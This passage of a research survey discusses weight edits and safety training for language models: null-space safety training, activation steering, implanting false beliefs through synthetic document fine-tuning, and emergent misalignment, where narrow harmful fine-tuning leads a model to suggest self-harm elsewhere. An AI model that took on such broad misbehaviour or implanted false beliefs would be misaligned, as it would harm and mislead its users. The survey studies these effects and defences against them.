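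NSPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, a safety classifier (Llama Guard 4) scores them, and training makes the safer ones more likely. Before training, Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of commonsense questions, math and code through the model and recorded the vectors entering its weight matrices. They built a projector $P$ from these vectors as AlphaEdit does, discarding directions with eigenvalues above 0.0005. During training, they multiplied every safety gradient by $P$ to keep each step out of the directions most prominent in the general examples' vectors.

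Niu and colleagues prove that the projected step still points the right way. If $Q$ is the original gradient, the inner product of the two is

$$\langle Q,QP\rangle=\|QP\|_F^2\ge0,$$

so a small enough step along $QP$ doesn't make the safety objective worse, to first order. The proof leaves open whether the step makes it any better. If everything the model needed to learn about safety lay in the protected directions, $QP$ would be zero and the model would learn nothing. The experiments are what show that this doesn't happen.

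The table gives percentage scores before and after NSPO. The first three tests count harmful responses, so lower is better. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary requests over those of an older model.

| Test | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 → 0.2 | 13.8 → 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 → 16.8 | 41.9 → 19.5 |
| ALERT | 3.8 → 1.0 | 8.6 → 0.8 |
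| MMLU | 63.8 → 63.6 | 71.7 → 71.7 |
| GSM8K | 75.4 → 76.4 | 81.7 → 82.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.2 → 93.2 | 94.4 → 94.3 |

Harmful responses fell sharply, while knowledge and math performance barely changed. Other methods achieved only one of these results. On Qwen, W-DOOR lowered the SORRY-Bench score to 15.0% but reduced GSM8K accuracy to 57.9%. BFPO, which trains on both helpfulness and safety data, kept GSM8K accuracy at 83.9% but lowered the SORRY-Bench score only to 34.3%.

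An ablation indicates that the result depends on the projection. Without a constraint, the same reinforcement learning made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. Adding the usual KL penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety. Replacing the penalty with the projection largely preserved both.

So there is room to change safety behavior in directions that general tasks use little. But when Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples used to build the projector from 500 to 2,000, general performance improved and safety got worse. Lowering the eigenvalue cutoff, which also protects more directions, had the same effect. This trade-off is what one would expect if safety and general ability used overlapping directions. If the directions were separate, protecting more of the general ones would not make safety worse.

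#### Why the reverse result doesn't protect refusals

Factual edits could still change refusals despite NSPO's success. Suppose that keys have three entries, two facts have the keys $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and a dangerous request has the key $(0.8,0,0.6)$. Safety training can use the third direction, $(0,0,1)$, to change the response to the request without affecting either fact. But the smallest edit that raises the output for the first fact by 1 is $(1,0,0)$, which doesn't affect the other fact but raises the output for the dangerous request by 0.8.

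The change $(1,0,-1.33)$ is harmless because it has the same effect on both facts and almost none on the request. But an editor will find it only if the protected sample includes the request, and the editors in the earlier sections protect Wikipedia text. NSPO therefore gives reason to think that an editor could protect refusals, but not that AlphaEdit does.

#### Steering without changing the weights

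*DNAlign* applies a similar projection to a model's activations as it generates text. A small network, trained on human preferences, estimates how good the finished response will be. At each token, DNAlign searches for an adjustment to the model's internal state that would raise this estimate, then removes the part of the adjustment that lies along the main directions of the model's activations on 20,000 neutral prompts.

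On HH-RLHF, a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, DNAlign raised the average score given by a separate reward model from 0.14 to 1.23 for Vicuna-7B and from 0.55 to 0.94 for Qwen-7B. RE-Control, a similar steering method, reached 0.96 and 0.72. DNAlign's responses also had at least as much word overlap with human-preferred answers as the unsteered models' responses did.

These results are weaker evidence of separation than NSPO's, partly because the reward model scores helpfulness as well as harmlessness. More fundamentally, the projection should have left responses to neutral prompts unchanged, but on SHP, a dataset of mostly harmless everyday questions, Vicuna's average reward rose from 0.39 to 1.08. Users might welcome that change, but it means the adjustment affected neutral prompts too.

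The paper justifies its sample of 20,000 prompts partly because that number far exceeds the 4,096 dimensions of the model's internal state, which should ensure full rank. The large sample makes the estimate of the main directions more reliable, but full rank leaves no exact null space, so any protection DNAlign offers comes from choosing which directions to treat as important.

### Separation by sensitivity

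Two behaviors can share keys and still be separable, because a change in a layer's output doesn't always change what the model writes. Let $F_r$ be the Fisher matrix computed on dangerous requests and the model's refusals. A weight change $u$ disturbs the refusals by about $\tfrac12u^\top F_ru$. Facts and refusals are separable in this sense if an editor can make its edits while keeping this quantity close to zero.

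This asks for less than separate directions do, which is why CrispEdit's constraint permits every edit that an exact version of AlphaEdit's would.

Ikram and colleagues include Adam-NSCL as a baseline in their experiments. It fine-tunes a model while projecting each step away from the directions that protected text uses, so it relies on activations, whereas CrispEdit relies on sensitivity. The table shows how much this difference can matter, with results in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 zsRE edits. Edit success was measured on prompts that asked the model to answer the question.

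| Method | Edit success | Instruction following | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuning, no projection | 46.8 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 29.6 | 39.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

Adam-NSCL did worse than fine-tuning with no protection. This fits the idea that instruction following, a disposition, is easier to separate from facts by sensitivity than by direction. But the methods may differ in other settings, so the table doesn't prove that activations are the wrong thing to protect.

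Ikram and colleagues build on earlier findings that a trained network is sensitive to weight changes in relatively few directions and barely affected by changes in the rest. With so many insensitive directions available, an editor could probably separate most pairs of behaviors, such as doing arithmetic and writing French. Success in separating facts from refusals would then reflect how many such directions a large network has, and wouldn't show that the network stores facts and dispositions differently.

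The separation is also local, because the Fisher matrix describes only small changes around the original weights. A direction that is harmless there may cause damage once the weights have moved. In an experiment with image classifiers, Ikram and colleagues recomputed the projector whenever the weights had moved by more than 25%, because the old one was no longer accurate.

### Edits that hardly spread

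Another weakness of the argument from unchanged dispositions is that the edits may not have changed much. A person who came to believe that Gazi University was in Glasgow would also revise beliefs about its climate, its students and which flights go there. If an edited model has only learned to output "Glasgow" after certain prompts, it isn't surprising that its refusals stay the same.

To measure this, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model than those in most editing experiments. Some of the facts were plausible, such as a golfer's refusal to join a rival league in 2022, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. Each came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true.

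They compared three ways of implanting these facts:

- putting the fact in the model's system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions;
- AlphaEdit, after a language model had broken the description down into single-sentence edits;
- synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook pages and other documents that take the fact for granted.

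To test whether a model believes the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, one could simply ask it for the right temperature. Slocum and colleagues also had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. They then challenged the belief, for example by telling the model that someone had trained it on something false, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

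AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact, but the model didn't use the fact consistently in related tasks and abandoned it when challenged. Prompted models applied the fact well but also tended to abandon it when challenged. SDF produced beliefs that the model applied in related questions, and all but the most absurd of these beliefs mostly survived the challenges.

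AlphaEdit's 94% generalization score on CounterFact is compatible with this, because the score measures whether the model gives the same answer to a paraphrased question, not whether it can use that answer for something else, such as an oven program.

A factual edit can change a disposition through interference or inference, and shallow edits test only for interference. Interference occurs when a weight change meant for one key alters the output for another. It doesn't depend on whether the model believes anything, and the collapse of models after several thousand AlphaEdit edits shows that the method can cause it. Inference occurs when the model accepts the new fact and behaves differently because of what follows from it. If an edit barely spreads even to closely related questions, the model is hardly drawing inferences from it, so unchanged refusals don't show how the model would behave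 if it did.

SDF would be a more demanding test, and there are already signs that deeper edits are harder to contain. In its basic form, SDF made models bring up the implanted fact in response to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding a tag to the start of each synthetic document and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages. They tested only factual beliefs and did not count refusals in any of their three kinds of test. A straightforward next step would be to repeat the experiment and run a refusal benchmark before and after training.

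### Keeping a harmful lesson narrow

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that a narrow change can spread widely when it alters a model deeply. In this phenomenon, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave in unrelated contexts. For example, a model trained on code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in answer to an everyday question. This training teaches a behavior rather than a fact, so it isn't knowledge editing, but it raises the same question of whether a change can be limited to its target.

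A KL penalty is a natural way to keep a learned behavior narrow. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Soligo and colleagues in which such a penalty suppressed the broad misbehavior, but the misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in only one domain, so training drifts towards the general solution unless it is constrained.

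If facts behaved the same way, later fine-tuning the model for another purpose might spread an edit that a constraint had kept narrow. This is speculative, because a typical factual edit is much simpler than a habit of writing insecure code, and Soligo and colleagues' result concerns only harmful behavior.

Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty of their own, measured on the fine-tuning data itself:

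$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0).$$

The two terms conflict because the first rewards the model for learning the training examples, while the second penalizes it for answering those same examples differently from the original model. The penalty prevented broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task and interfered with learning harmless tasks that required new behavior, such as an artificial arithmetic task. MEND avoids this conflict by measuring its penalty on unrelated questions.

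Mixing other examples into the training data worked better. Kaczér and colleagues took ordinary instructions and answers and picked those to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the aligned model did. They dropped refusals because these made the fine-tuned models' answers less coherent. With this mixture, the model could learn the narrow task without misbehaving elsewhere, so a narrow solution exists. But training reached it only when the data included examples of behavior that should stay the same. Knowledge editors similarly depend on their protected samples.

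Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied only the learning schedule, looking for a better solution, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. They also found moderate to high overlap between the activation directions the model used on the training prompts and those it used on the unrelated test prompts. Where the overlap was greater, fine-tuning tended to shift both sets of activations in more similar ways. This is some of the most direct evidence that shared activation directions carry a narrow change into other behavior, though a correlation can't establish that they are the cause.

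Two papers give reasons to be careful with all of these results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because of differences in response length. With lengths matched, the researchers could make the same model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual misalignment score varies considerably with the choice of judge and fails to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability, a problem that also affects refusal tests of edited models. It describes the cause of the broad spread as still contested.

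### Defining unrelated behavior

Some changes in a disposition should not count as damage, although so far all of them have. Suppose a model wrongly classes a poisonous mushroom as edible, and an edit corrects this. The model should then stop suggesting recipes for the mushroom and start warning people who have picked some. It should also refuse to explain how to hide the mushroom in a relative's dinner, which it might previously have treated as a cooking question. An editing method that left all these responses unchanged would get a perfect score for preserving behavior but leave the model dangerous.

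Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that nobody has a general answer to what an edit should change. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational agent should respond to new information. They list 12 open problems, several of which bear on what counts as unrelated to an edit.

The right response to new information depends on what else an agent believes. Two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they start with different background beliefs, so a surprising change after an edit may be an error or a sensible inference. Telling which would require knowing the model's other beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked them.

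A new fact is often compatible with several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American or both Canadian, and there is no agreed way to decide what probability an edited model should assign to each. Even when the direction of a change is clear, its size may not be. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should affect how likely one thinks it is to be venomous, but it is hard to say by how much.

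Edits also come without a source or explanation, as in Hase and colleagues' example of an edit that places Seattle's Space Needle in London. The Gazi University edit also lacks an explanation. Most of the university's professors are probably still Turkish if it has moved to Glasgow, but probably not if it was always there.

To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after each edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones, and the edits generalized poorly to related facts. This agrees with what Slocum and colleagues found in a far larger model. But the standard could be calculated only because the training data came from a simple artificial world, and it covers facts, not refusals.

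The best reply to these difficulties is that they don't affect a large core of behavior. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent is equally dangerous whether Gazi University has moved to Glasgow or was always there. No reasonable set of background beliefs connects the university's location to the danger of the request. If a model starts to comply after such an edit, we can conclude that the edit damaged it without needing a theory of belief revision.

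The core is less clear for demographic bias, because group membership can be evidence about other things. Someone who knew only a scientist's gender might reasonably use it to guess the scientist's field. In Halevy and colleagues' tests, though, edits to a person's gender made models lose previously correct answers about that person's field of work. Correcting someone's gender is no reason to doubt what is already known about their career.

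Many edits could also make facts and dispositions harder to separate. Hase and colleagues ask whether a language model has one set of beliefs or imitates different speakers depending on the context. If it imitates speakers, thousands of false edits could make it imitate an unreliable one, which might also explain why truthfulness scores fell after some CounterFact edits. Benchmarks built from true corrections would avoid this problem and are closer to the intended use of editors.

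A refusal test can separate the clear cases from the doubtful ones. Most of its dangerous requests should be unrelated to any edited subject, and every lost refusal among them counts as damage. Requests that concern an edited subject, such as the mushroom, belong in a second set, where people judge which changes each edit justifies.
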